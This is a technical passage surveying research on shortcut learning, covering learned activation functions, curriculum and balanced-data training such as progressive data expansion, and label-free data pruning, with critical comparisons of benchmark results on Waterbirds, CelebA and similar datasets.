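Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, let training determine the shape of the activation function. They represent it as a spline, here a chain of straight segments joining about 50 control points spaced evenly between −5 and 5. The heights of the points, $\psi$, are free, so the function can be smooth, jagged or periodic. An outer loop adjusts these heights, and an inner loop trains the network's ordinary weights $\theta$:

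$$\min_{\psi}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\psi), \psi\big), \qquad \theta^*(\psi) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta, \psi).$$

NAS-OoD has the same two-level structure, with building blocks in place of control points. In practice the procedure runs as follows.

1. Set all heights to zero, or to the values of ReLU.
2. Draw new random weights for the network and a new split of the data into training and validation examples.
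3. Train the weights for a number of steps with the activation function fixed.
4. Measure the loss on the validation examples and move the heights a little in the direction that lowers it.
5. Go back to step 2 and train for one step longer, until validation performance gets worse.

After the search, the learned function is fixed, and a new network is trained from scratch with it as usual. Using fresh weights in every round of the search keeps the function from adapting to one network. The search takes a lot of compute and often gets stuck in poor solutions, so Teney and colleagues ran it on small networks, with several restarts, and kept the function that did best on validation data.

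One test of the procedure used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with the network predicting the class number as a quantity. Accuracy was 53.1% with ReLU and 57.2% with the best learned function. Learned functions averaged 56.6% over restarts, so the gain didn't depend on one lucky run. Tuning the heights to lower the training loss, without separate validation data, gave 56.7%. Validation data therefore made little difference here, where they came from the same distribution as the training data, but they matter far more when the distributions differ, as in the shortcut experiment.

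### Total variation as a measure of complexity

To find out whether learned functions help by making networks more complex, Teney and colleagues needed a measure that works for inputs with many dimensions. They draw a straight line between two training examples, $x_1$ and $x_n$, evaluate the network at points along it, and add up the changes in its output:

$$\mathrm{TV}(f) \approx \mathbb{E}_{x_1, x_n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \big|f(x_{i+1}) - f(x_i)\big|.$$

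In the detailed version, Teney and colleagues average over 200 lines with 100 points each, and choose end points with different labels. They first subtract the straight line that joins the two end values, so that a linear model scores zero. Three invented networks with five points on one path show the effect:

| Outputs along the path | Sum of changes | Sum after subtracting the straight line |
|---|---|---|
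| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |

The raw sum is the same for the steady rise and the sudden jump, because both go from 0 to 1 without decreasing. The corrected sum distinguishes them and ranks the network that goes up and down as the most complex.

Multiplying all of a network's outputs by ten multiplies its total variation by ten. The network with a single jump would then score 15, five times as much as the one that goes up and down. Chang and colleagues argue that measures based on changes in output can't distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. When they smoothed the activation functions of a CLIP model, their version of total variation stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, while their frequency-based measure showed a clear trend.

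The measure seems adequate for small networks. Teney and colleagues found that it agreed closely with a Fourier-based measure across many tanh networks on one tabular dataset. They compare scores only within a dataset because the distances between examples differ between datasets.

### Steering a network from the digit to the photograph

For the shortcut experiment, Teney and colleagues used a harder version of MNIST-CIFAR with all ten classes from each source, and again tested the networks with either the digit or the photograph scrambled. The networks were fully connected, with one hidden layer of 32 units.

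With ReLU, accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing when only the photograph predicted the label, which agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding for two classes. The researchers then learned two activation functions, one using validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label and the other using images in which only the digit did. Each function shifted the network's reliance towards the feature it was tuned for, with the rest of the network and the training images unchanged.

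The shift was incomplete. Even with the function tuned for photographs, the network recognised them less well than a ReLU network trained on data where only the photograph was informative. With longer training it gradually went back to relying mainly on the digit, so the result depends on stopping early. It also depends to some extent on spectral normalisation, which limits the size of the weights in each layer and made the differences between functions clearer. When Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographed house numbers (SVHN) in place of CIFAR, they found a similar but less distinct effect.

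Teney and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that gradient descent does not make simplicity bias inevitable. The drift suggests a more limited conclusion: the activation function can change which feature the network learns first, but over a long run, training still favours the digit. They themselves say that the dynamics of training matter too.

As with the feature sieve, the validation images show which feature is wanted, and Teney and colleagues don't compare the method with refitting the last layer on the same images. But fifty control points can't store what a truck looks like, so the network still had to learn to recognize the photographs from ambiguous training images. Teney and colleagues say their findings could lead to a remedy for distribution shift, "though no such claim is made here".

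A learned activation function would be more useful if it also worked on data for which no such validation images exist. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by searching for activation functions with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly propose and revise programs. They trained a small network with each candidate to learn a mathematical function on one range of inputs, such as 0 to 0.5, and scored it on another, such as 0.5 to 1.

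Several of the best candidates add a wave to GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. One is $\mathrm{GELU}(x) + 0.1\sin x$, which lowered the average error outside the training range from 0.093 with ReLU to 0.055. Of the four functions that Vitvitskyi and colleagues studied most closely, the one with the lowest error (0.030) did poorly on every new dataset, which shows how easily a function can fit one particular shift. The simpler GELU variants transferred to new datasets and did better than ReLU overall on four standard benchmarks. None of these benchmarks contains a planted shortcut, so the results don't show whether the variants help networks avoid shortcuts.

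### Where ReLU is hard to beat

Teney and colleagues found that learned activation functions brought almost no benefit on ordinary image classification, with slight gains on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and none on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. When the search started from ReLU, it arrived at a function very similar to GELU, but starting from zero led to wave-like functions that performed about as well. The standard functions may suit these image tasks because researchers developed modern networks largely on them.

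The result was different when the network had to predict the class number of the same images as a quantity (regression). With four hidden layers, learned activation functions raised accuracy from 42.9% to 54.1% on SVHN and from 16.1% to 22.6% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose with total variation in this task but not in classification, which supports the idea that regression needs a more complex function. But complexity doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy, because on SVHN, networks with ReLU and networks with learned functions differed in accuracy even at the same total variation.

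These learned functions rarely transferred between datasets. In the image regression results, a function learned on one dataset beat ReLU on another in only 4 of 12 cases. The function learned on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on MNIST from 76.7% to 57.6%.

Learned activation functions also helped on tabular data, where each column is a separate variable such as a date or a category. A small change in one column can abruptly change the right answer, and ReLU networks often do worse than decision trees, which handle such jumps well. Across 16 datasets, Teney and colleagues closed this gap with learned functions. Using a separate function for each input column worked even better and sometimes outperformed the trees. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and on some, ReLU's was already close to the best.

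The largest gains came in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. ReLU networks often fit the training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay called grokking. On addition modulo 27, a network with a learned activation function converged about ten times faster, and the delay almost disappeared. The learned functions resembled sine waves, which suit a task that repeats. With further training, some of these networks lost accuracy, but ReLU networks that had learned to solve the task did not.

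In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the same approach produced a similar pattern in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. On addition and nested arithmetic, learned functions made training two to three times as fast. Most of this benefit disappeared on other algorithmic tasks, where many of the functions did worse than the standard design. On simple English stories, accuracy usually improved by less than one percentage point. Unlike in the image results, GELU was usually not even a local optimum for text. Teney and colleagues caution that their models are tiny and that the differences may vanish with more data.

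## Starting from balanced data and adding the rest gradually

Networks usually see their training examples in random order. Curriculum learning chooses the order instead, typically putting easy examples before hard ones. This works well for people and animals, but Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, describe the evidence for neural networks as sparse and less conclusive. They calculated the best order for a small network whose inputs contain relevant and irrelevant numbers, with more variation in the irrelevant ones for harder examples. At a constant learning rate, the best order was easy, hard, then easy again. With a strong penalty on large weights, starting with hard examples was best. When they also optimised the learning rate, starting with easy examples was best in every setting they tried, and the best learning rate dropped sharply at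 the switch to hard examples.

Training on easy examples first is risky when the data contain a shortcut, because the easiest examples are usually the ones where the shortcut predicts the correct label. In progressive data expansion, Deng and colleagues therefore select the starting examples for balance rather than difficulty. They first train the network on a small subset in which the shortcut does not predict the label, then add the remaining data a few examples at a time.

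### A race between two features

The method comes from the paper's theorem about a small convolutional network in which each unit cubes its weighted input. Each input has a core patch of strength $\beta_c$ and a spurious patch of strength $\beta_s$, and the spurious patch agrees with the label on a share $\alpha$ of the examples. If a unit's weights match the core pattern with strength $c$ and the spurious pattern with strength $s$, the core patch adds $\beta_c^3c^3$ to the score of the correct label. The spurious patch adds $\beta_s^3s^3$ when it agrees with the label and subtracts the same amount when it conflicts.

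Early in training the network is undecided about every example, so all examples count equally in the gradient. With learning rate $\eta$, each step changes the two weights by roughly

$$\Delta c \approx \tfrac32\,\eta\,\beta_c^3\,c^2, \qquad \Delta s \approx \tfrac32\,\eta\,\beta_s^3\,(2\alpha-1)\,s^2.$$

The factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the share of examples that push $s$ up, $\alpha$, minus the share that push it down, $1-\alpha$. All examples push $c$ in the same direction, so $c$ has no such factor.

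Each weight grows in proportion to its own square, so it grows very slowly at first and then shoots up. A small advantage in the coefficient decides which weight shoots up first. Suppose both weights start at the same small value and the shortcut's coefficient is twice the core feature's. If the steps are treated as continuous, the core weight has only doubled by the time the shortcut weight shoots up. Even if the core feature's coefficient is 90% of the shortcut's, the core weight has grown only tenfold from a tiny start. From then on, the network classifies most examples by the shortcut, and the core feature gets little further gradient.

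The network therefore learns the shortcut first if the shortcut's coefficient is larger, which is the condition $\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3\,(2\alpha-1)$ given earlier. At $\alpha = 0.95$, this holds whenever $\beta_c$ is below about $0.97\,\beta_s$, but at $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta_c$ has to be below about $0.58\,\beta_s$. The theorem also shows that if $\beta_c > \beta_s$, the network learns the core feature first, however strong the correlation. It doesn't cover the range between these two conditions, which is narrow at $\alpha = 0.95$ but runs from about $0.58\,\beta_s$ to $\beta_s$ at $\alpha = 0.6$. The exact thresholds come from the cubic activation function, which practical networks don't use, but strength and correlation can probably trade off against each other in those networks too.

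At $\alpha = 0.5$, the shortcut's gradient cancels from the start because agreeing and conflicting examples contribute equally in opposite directions. If a unit then picks up a little of the shortcut by chance, the network does slightly worse on the conflicting examples, so their gradients outweigh those of the agreeing examples and partly undo the change.

### From the theory to an algorithm

Progressive data expansion uses this cancellation to give the core feature a head start.

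1. Sort the training examples into groups by label and spurious feature.
2. Build a warm-up set by sampling each group down to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, this means 56 images from each of the four groups.
3. Train the whole network on the warm-up set for a fixed number of passes.
4. Add a few of the remaining examples, with similar numbers from each group as far as possible, and train for several more passes.
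5. Repeat step 4. Once the small groups run out, all new examples come from the larger ones.
6. Keep the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 4,795 | 162,770 | 269,038 |
| Warm-up set | 224 | 5,548 | 13,705 |
| Passes over the warm-up set | 140 | 16 | 15 |
| Examples per addition | 10 | 50 | 300 |
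| Passes after each addition | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Momentum is supposed to keep the network on course once the data stop being balanced. Instead of following only the latest gradient, training with momentum follows a running average:

$$g_{t+1} = \gamma\, g_t + (1-\gamma)\nabla L(W_t), \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, g_{t+1},$$

where $W$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\gamma$ for the share of the old average that survives each step. During the warm-up, this average points towards the core feature. Deng and colleagues argue that it continues to strengthen that feature when new examples arrive, so the core feature can outgrow the shortcut although the new data favour the shortcut.

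They tested this on 10,000 examples generated from their model, with 98% agreement, $\beta_c = 0.2$ and $\beta_s = 1$. This is an extreme case, since the shortcut's coefficient is 120 times the core feature's. When they swapped the values of $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$, ordinary training learned the core feature despite the same 98% agreement, as the theory predicts.

| Training on the artificial data | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
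|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| Warm-up, then all data at once, momentum reset | 67.7 | 98.9 |
| Warm-up, then all data at once | 74.2 | 99.0 |
| Warm-up, then gradual additions, momentum reset | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| Warm-up, then gradual additions | 93.0 | 93.0 |

Adding the rest of the data gradually raises worst-group accuracy by 19 points over adding it all at once, but lowers overall accuracy by six points. With gradual addition, the network does almost equally well on every group, so it seems to ignore the shortcut entirely, and 93% is about what it achieves with the core feature alone. The network that received all the data at once uses both features, so it does better on the 98% of examples where the shortcut helps and worse on the rest.

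### How much momentum explains

In these tests, resetting the momentum after the warm-up lowered worst-group accuracy by half a point when the rest of the data was added gradually and by 6.5 points when it was added all at once. Momentum matters far less than how quickly the data is added, but it seems to reduce reliance on the shortcut slightly. The gap between overall and worst-group accuracy was 2.3 points with the reset and almost zero without it.

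Deng and colleagues report a much larger effect on Waterbirds. They write that after a reset, the network soon picks up spurious features and its accuracy declines swiftly. This is hard to explain by momentum alone, because old gradients soon fade from the running average. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value in the artificial test, the warm-up's contribution shrinks to about 1.5% after 40 steps. Ten passes over some 230 images in batches of 64 take about 40 steps, so if the Waterbirds runs used the same value, hardly any of the warm-up's momentum was left by the second addition. There may also have been little momentum to begin with, since gradients are small once a network has fitted its 224 images.

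The weights themselves more likely carry what the network learned in the warm-up. Once the core feature gives the right answer on most new examples, those examples contribute little to the gradient, so there is little pressure to learn the shortcut. This effect, called gradient starvation, here favours the core feature. It would also explain why the pace matters. In the artificial data, the core feature fails on about 7% of examples, and the shortcut gives the right answer on most of these. If hundreds of them arrive together, they push the network strongly towards the shortcut.

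### Results on photographs and comments

Deng and colleagues compared their method with group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss, and with training on the balanced warm-up set alone. All three methods need group labels. The team used image networks pretrained on ImageNet and a text network pretrained on books and Wikipedia.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
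|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.0 | 45.0 | 58.2 |
| Balanced subset alone | 86.9 | 86.1 | 64.7 |
| Group DRO | 86.7 | 86.3 | 69.4 |
| Progressive data expansion, after the warm-up | 86.0 | 87.8 | 67.7 |
| Progressive data expansion, final network | 90.3 | 91.0 | 71.5 |

The warm-up accounts for 79% of the total gain over ordinary training on Waterbirds, 93% on CelebA and 71% on CivilComments. The later stage adds three to four points of worst-group accuracy, and on CivilComments it also raises average accuracy from 78.8% to 86.3%.

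These last few points probably don't come from adding the rest of the data, because the chosen networks saw very little of it. In practice, they trained on a slightly enlarged balanced subset. On Waterbirds, the best version appeared after training equivalent to 8.9 passes over the full dataset, or about 42,700 images counting repeats. The warm-up used 31,360 of these, which leaves enough for four or five additions, or 40 to 50 new images out of more than 4,500. By the same calculation, the average stopping point on CelebA falls within the first addition, after 50 new images out of 157,000, and on CivilComments it comes after roughly 3,500 of 255,000 comments.

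After the warm-up on Waterbirds, Deng and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its earlier value, a kind of reduction they call essential. Without the cut, worst-group accuracy ended at 85.4%, no higher than before any data were added. With a cut to a thousandth, it reached 89.5%. Lowering the learning rate late in training often improves accuracy on its own, and Mignacco and Mori found it to be optimal when the data change. Deng and colleagues do not report what happens if training continues on the balanced subset at the lower rate, so it is unclear how much the new examples contribute.

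Adding 50 images at a time instead of 10 lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 90.3% to 88.1%. A slower pace also worked better on the artificial data.

The results also don't show that the network learned a complex feature that it would otherwise have missed. Izmailov and colleagues found that a network pretrained on ImageNet already reaches 88.2% on Waterbirds when only its last layer is refitted. The theory assumes that training starts from random weights, which is true only of the artificial tests.

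### How strong the baselines were

Part of progressive data expansion's lead over group DRO on Waterbirds comes from data augmentation, which makes small random changes to the training images. Progressive data expansion scored 90.3% with augmentation, while group DRO scored 86.7% without it. When neither method used augmentation, progressive data expansion scored 88.9%, which reduces its lead from 3.6 points to 2.2. Group DRO fell to 85.7% with augmentation. Deng and colleagues suggest that the random changes make it harder for group DRO to converge at the very small learning rate it needs.

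They say group DRO uses a small learning rate because it shows the network examples from small groups more often than examples from large ones. If training is fast, the network fits the small groups before it has seen much of the large groups, and the large groups then dominate the gradient. At the learning rate of progressive data expansion, group DRO reached only 77.3% on Waterbirds. At its usual rate, it needed the equivalent of 92 passes over the data to reach its best version, about ten times as many as progressive data expansion. Speed is probably the least disputed advantage of progressive data expansion, though training on a balanced subset is also fast.

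Other papers report quite different scores for the same baselines. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA for Group DRO, the same scores as in the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues. Progressive data expansion scores a point lower than this on Waterbirds and two points higher on CelebA.

Training on a balanced subset can also score higher than it did here. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested 50 combinations of settings for each method, five times each. Training on a balanced subset scored 89.1% on Waterbirds, 85.6% on CelebA and 71.8% on CivilComments, against 87.1%, 86.9% and 69.9% for group DRO. These differences were within the margin of error, and training on the subset took about a seventh of the time.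 If these scores are the fair baseline, progressive data expansion leads by about one point on Waterbirds and still by about five on CelebA. The CivilComments scores are harder to compare because Idrissi and colleagues used the coarser groups, while Deng and colleagues built their warm-up set from combinations of all eight identities.

A set somewhat larger than the balanced subset may still be a good compromise. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied a similar trade-off in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, balancing classes instead of groups. When training repeats examples from the smaller class to match the larger one, the network can memorise them, and worst-group accuracy collapsed in long runs on CelebA and CivilComments. Discarding examples from the larger class avoids the repetition but can remove useful data, including members of a small group within that class. On Waterbirds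 and CivilComments, discarding only some of those examples and then sampling the classes equally did better than either method alone.

The main drawback of progressive data expansion is that it needs group labels. To find 56 waterbirds on land, somebody has to label the backgrounds of most of the training set. Choosing the stopping point also requires labelled validation images, and Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter more for this choice than for training. Last-layer retraining uses the validation labels directly, and it scores higher on Waterbirds but a little lower on the other two datasets. Progressive data expansion also can't start if the training data contain no conflicting examples, because the smallest group is then empty. It therefore can't be used on MNIST-CIFAR, where ordinary training most completely fails to learn the complex feature.

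### Tests on other data

Two later papers tested the method beyond the original benchmarks. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists scores of 77.4% for the method and 80.3% for group DRO on the worst group of MetaShift, another set of photographs with a spurious feature. On Colored MNIST, the method scored 90.7% and group DRO scored 88.3%, a gap smaller than group DRO's standard deviation of 4.5 points. In the same comparison, a newer method that also uses group labels reached 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA.

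*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* used a harder test, in which the smallest group changed between training and testing. On CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, and all of those in the test set did. Progressive data expansion fell from 91.0% to 56.3%, with a standard deviation of 11 points across runs. Group DRO fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, while the paper's own method, which also guards against changes within each group, scored 72.1%. On Waterbirds, the training images of waterbirds on land showed only waterfowl, and the test images showed only seabirds. Progressive data expansion scored 84.4% on this test and group DRO scored 91.7%.

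A balanced subset removes only the correlation with the labelled feature. On Waterbirds, it also gives a quarter of the weight to a few dozen images, so any other peculiarity of those images has a large influence. On CelebA, glasses, which were unrelated to the labelled shortcut, were enough to undo most of the method's advantage over ordinary training.

### Later curricula, and the opposite order

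*Elastic Representation* (2025) adds a penalty on the network's features, modeled on elastic net, a regression method that tends to share weight between correlated inputs instead of choosing one. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* reports that progressive data expansion with this penalty scores 90.4% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. These scores are less than half a point higher than those of progressive data expansion alone.

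*Curriculum-enhanced GroupDRO* (Barbalau, 2024) selects examples by difficulty as well as balancing them. It first trains an ordinary network for one pass and ranks the examples by their loss, then trains a new network in five stages. The first stage uses the easiest fifth of the conflicting examples and an equal number of the hardest agreeing ones, and each later stage adds another fifth. The hardest agreeing examples are presumably those where the shortcut is least obvious, so the network has less chance to learn it. The final stage uses all the data but samples agreeing and conflicting examples equally often. Barbalau presents this as the first curriculum for such data, although Deng and colleagues had published theirs a year earlier.

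| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 70.6 |
| Group DRO, easiest examples first | 49.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Barbalau's curriculum, easiest agreeing examples first | 84.3 | 89.4 | 71.4 |
| Barbalau's curriculum, hardest agreeing examples first | 84.8 | 89.8 | 73.5 |

Reversing the order of the agreeing examples changes little on the two image datasets, so most of the gain on Waterbirds must come from other parts of the schedule, such as the equal numbers. The final 84.8% is lower than Deng and colleagues got from a balanced subset alone, though the experiments used different settings.

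The two zeros in the second row may come from networks that always predicted the more common label, "not blond" or "not toxic". That would explain why average accuracy in those runs was 86.7% and 82.0%, with no variation between runs. The 49.4% on Waterbirds is better evidence that an ordinary curriculum, which starts with easy examples, strengthens a shortcut.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Debiasing*, nevertheless had success with the opposite order, and without group labels. They adapted language models to new tasks by training only a small number of added weights. This saves memory, but the models learned examples that agree with a shortcut quickly and conflicting ones very slowly. To estimate how strongly each example agrees with a shortcut, Lee and colleagues trained a tiny language model on the same task and recorded the probability $p_i$ that it gave to the correct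 label. At stage $t$ of $T$, the main model sees example $i$ with a probability proportional to

$$p_i^{\,S}, \qquad S = b - \frac{2t}{T}.$$

With $b = 1$, $S$ falls from about 1 to −1. At first, an example with $p_i = 0.9$ is three times as likely to appear as one with $p_i = 0.3$. Halfway through, the two are equally likely, and by the end the example with $p_i = 0.3$ is three times as likely.

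An experiment with a one-billion-weight Llama model compared this curriculum with the reverse order and with no curriculum. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and checking claims against evidence (FEVER). The test sets contain examples on which common shortcuts fail.

| Accuracy out of distribution (%) | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting examples first | 59.8 | 59.4 |
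| No curriculum | 61.3 | 65.2 |
| Agreeing examples first | 65.1 | 67.3 |

These results contradict those of Deng and colleagues less directly than they seem to. "Conflicting first" here means starting with the examples that are hardest for the tiny model, which are not a balanced set. Some may be hard only because their labels are wrong. The schedule also ends mostly with examples that agree with the shortcut, which can teach the network the shortcut at the end of training.

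The more successful schedules end similarly. Lee and colleagues finish with more weight on conflicting examples, Barbalau samples conflicting and non-conflicting examples equally in the final stage, and the networks that Deng and colleagues selected had stopped training while their data were still almost balanced. The mix of examples late in training may therefore matter more than what comes first. One could test this by training two networks with the same balanced final stage and varying only the order of examples before it.

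## Changing the mix of examples without group labels

Progressive data expansion needs group labels to balance its starting set. Without labels, the main clue to which examples conflict with the shortcut is how the network learns them, such as how quickly the loss on each one falls. Two recent methods use this clue to decide which examples to discard. In an experiment with small transformers, however, the networks learned the true rule more often when the training data were less balanced.

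### A hundred examples can teach a shortcut

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, tested which examples teach a network a shortcut. They drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 training images from one CIFAR-10 class (2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set). They then drew the same line on every test image of a second class and counted how many of these the network assigned to the first.

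The result depended on which 100 images had the line. Mulchandani and Kim had first trained a network on the unaltered images and, early in training, scored each example by its error,

$$\lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2,$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A high score means that the object is hard to recognise. With the line on the 100 easiest images, the network relied on it early in training but later stopped, and in the end it misclassified almost none of the test images. With the line on the 100 hardest images, it misclassified nearly all of them.

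Gradient starvation probably explains the difference. If the object is easy to recognise, the network soon classifies the image by the object, and little gradient is left for learning the line. If the object is hard to recognise, learning the line is the easiest way to lower the loss.

A test on text gave a similar result. MultiNLI (also called MNLI) asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Mulchandani and Kim removed all examples with negation words, then added "never" to the end of 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. They measured worst-group accuracy on examples from the other two classes with "never" added. It was 67.4% if no training example contained the word, 55.2% if the 100 easiest contradictions did, and 1.0% if the 100 hardest did. They conclude that examples with easy core features do not contribute to the shortcut. The image results support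 this, but on text, adding the word to even the easiest examples lowered accuracy by 12 points.

### Removing the hardest examples

If a network learns the shortcut from a few hard examples, deleting them should prevent this. The method scores every example's difficulty early in training, deletes the same share of the hardest examples from each class, and trains a new network on the rest. It needs no group labels if the examples with the shortcut are spread evenly over the range of difficulty, because the hardest examples then include the harmful ones.

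Mulchandani and Kim found such an even spread when the shortcut was weak. In one test, a network learned to tell men from women in CelebA photos. Half of the men in the training set wore glasses and none of the women did, so the network often mistook women with glasses for men. Deleting a small share of the hardest images substantially reduced these errors. In a version that used labels to delete only men with glasses, removing the hardest 10% of them was enough, while removing the easiest 97% did not help. Pruning also helped on Hard ImageNet, where networks mistake dog sleds for skis because both appear with snow, trees and people.

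When the shortcut is strong, most of the hardest examples conflict with it, so deleting them removes the main evidence against it. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and deleted the hardest examples only from groups that contain the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI.

They describe these results as the state of the art, but their own table lists 77.7% for group DRO on MultiNLI. The table also omits last-layer retraining on validation data, which reached 92.9% on Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues got 89.1% on Waterbirds by training on a randomly chosen balanced subset, so choosing the hardest examples to delete may add only a point or two.

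In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) test selecting examples by difficulty, without group labels, when shortcuts are strong. They use the same error score on four datasets, including a ten-digit Colored MNIST, in which colour matches the digit in 99.5% of images; MetaShift, which contains cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors; and UrbanCars-B, which contains city and country cars on matching or mismatched backgrounds.

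| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Without the hardest 20% | 28.6 | 0.0 | 66.0 | 32.7 |
| Only the hardest 10% | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |

Deleting the hardest fifth of the examples made results worse on every dataset, and much worse on three. Label-free pruning is therefore safe only if the shortcut is known to be weak. One could check this by looking at how the examples with the shortcut are distributed by difficulty, but that requires labels for the shortcut.

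Keeping only the hardest examples worked on Waterbirds but failed badly on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion from ten datasets, five difficulty scores and several selection rules. Preferring difficult examples sometimes weakened the spurious correlation in the selected data, but this did not reliably make the trained network more robust.

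Part of the problem is that examples can be hard for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, and some scores don't distinguish these examples well from ones that conflict with the shortcut. One score counts how often a network learns an example and then forgets it. Dharmasiri and colleagues measured how well each score ranked conflicting examples above the others, using average precision, where 100% is a perfect ranking. The forgetting score reached 23.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 4.7% for a random order, but only 35.9% on MetaShift, where a random order reached 30.4%.

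### Separate scores for the shortcut and the core feature

Fazla and Hashemi try to solve this by giving each example two difficulty scores. For example, a waterbird on land might be scored as hard based on the background but easy based on the bird itself.

1. Train a network to be biased. After each pass through the data, weight every example by $e^{-\ell/\tilde\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its loss and $\tilde\ell$ the median loss. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with five times that loss gets 0.007. Examples that the shortcut explains come to dominate.
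2. Freeze this network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's class probabilities to the second one's scores.
3. Average each example's loss over training, separately for the two networks. The first average measures how hard the example is by the shortcut, and the second how hard it is by the core feature.
4. Sort the examples into two clusters by their losses in the biased network. Keep the high-loss cluster, which should hold the conflicting examples, up to the number of examples wanted.
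5. Fill any remaining places from the low-loss cluster, using the core-feature score.
6. Train an ordinary network on the selected examples.

The second step works like the combined prediction in DeNetDM. Suppose there are two classes and the biased network gives the correct class a probability of 95%. Before the second network has learned anything, the combined prediction is also 95%, so the example contributes little gradient. If the biased network gives the correct class only 5%, the gradient is 19 times as large. The second network therefore learns mainly from examples that the biased network gets wrong.

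An example's average loss over training approximates its memorisation score, an older measure that takes much more computation. The score measures how much less likely a network is to classify the example correctly if that example is left out of its training set.

The method fills the last places according to how much data the user wants to keep. Below 40%, it divides the low-loss cluster into 50 equal bins by core-feature difficulty and draws from all of them to keep the examples varied. At 40% or more, it takes the examples with the easiest core features, for the reason Mulchandani and Kim found. On Colored MNIST, it takes the easiest however much data is kept.

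The main results use a tenth of the training data.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Tenth chosen with group labels | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Tenth chosen by the two scores | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

These are large gains over training on all the data, and on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B they match the gains from using group labels. However, average accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 98.0% to 92.8%. Sets chosen with a ResNet-50 also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 8 to 16 points in three other architectures.

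On two of the datasets, most of the gain probably comes from balancing conflicting images with the others. Waterbirds has 240 conflicting images, and the selected set is a tenth of the training set, or 480 images, so conflicting images make up half of it if the clustering finds them all. The same is true of UrbanCars-B, which has 400 conflicting images out of 8,000. To test the effect of the core-feature score alone, Fazla and Hashemi replaced the clustering with true group labels and compared choosing the remaining images by score with choosing them at random. Using the score gave 92.1% on Waterbirds and 85.2% on UrbanCars-B, while random choice gave 92.7% and 84.0%.

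The core-feature score matters more on Colored MNIST, where only 257 images conflict with the shortcut. A tenth of the data is about 5,300 images, so 95% of the selected images still agree with the shortcut, and the choice of those images matters. With true group labels, choosing the images with the easiest digits gave 88.3% and choosing at random gave 71.7%, though the random version varied by 14 points between runs. This fits the finding that a shortcut does less harm in examples whose core feature is easy.

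The label-free method's lead on MetaShift is less impressive than it looks. A tenth of the dataset is 180 images, and the full dataset has 300 conflicting images, so the method with group labels filled its whole quota with conflicting images and reversed the correlation. With a fifth of the data, the method with group labels scored 80.8% and the label-free method scored 76.9%.

The method uses no group labels to select examples or stop training, but the user must still choose how much data to keep. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when keeping 10% of the data, 88.6% with 40% and 83.7% with 80%. On MetaShift, keeping 40% worked best. Users couldn't tell which share to choose without some conflicting examples to test on. The networks' other settings came from earlier papers, and most methods in this field use group labels to choose such settings.

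### A stronger shortcut that helped

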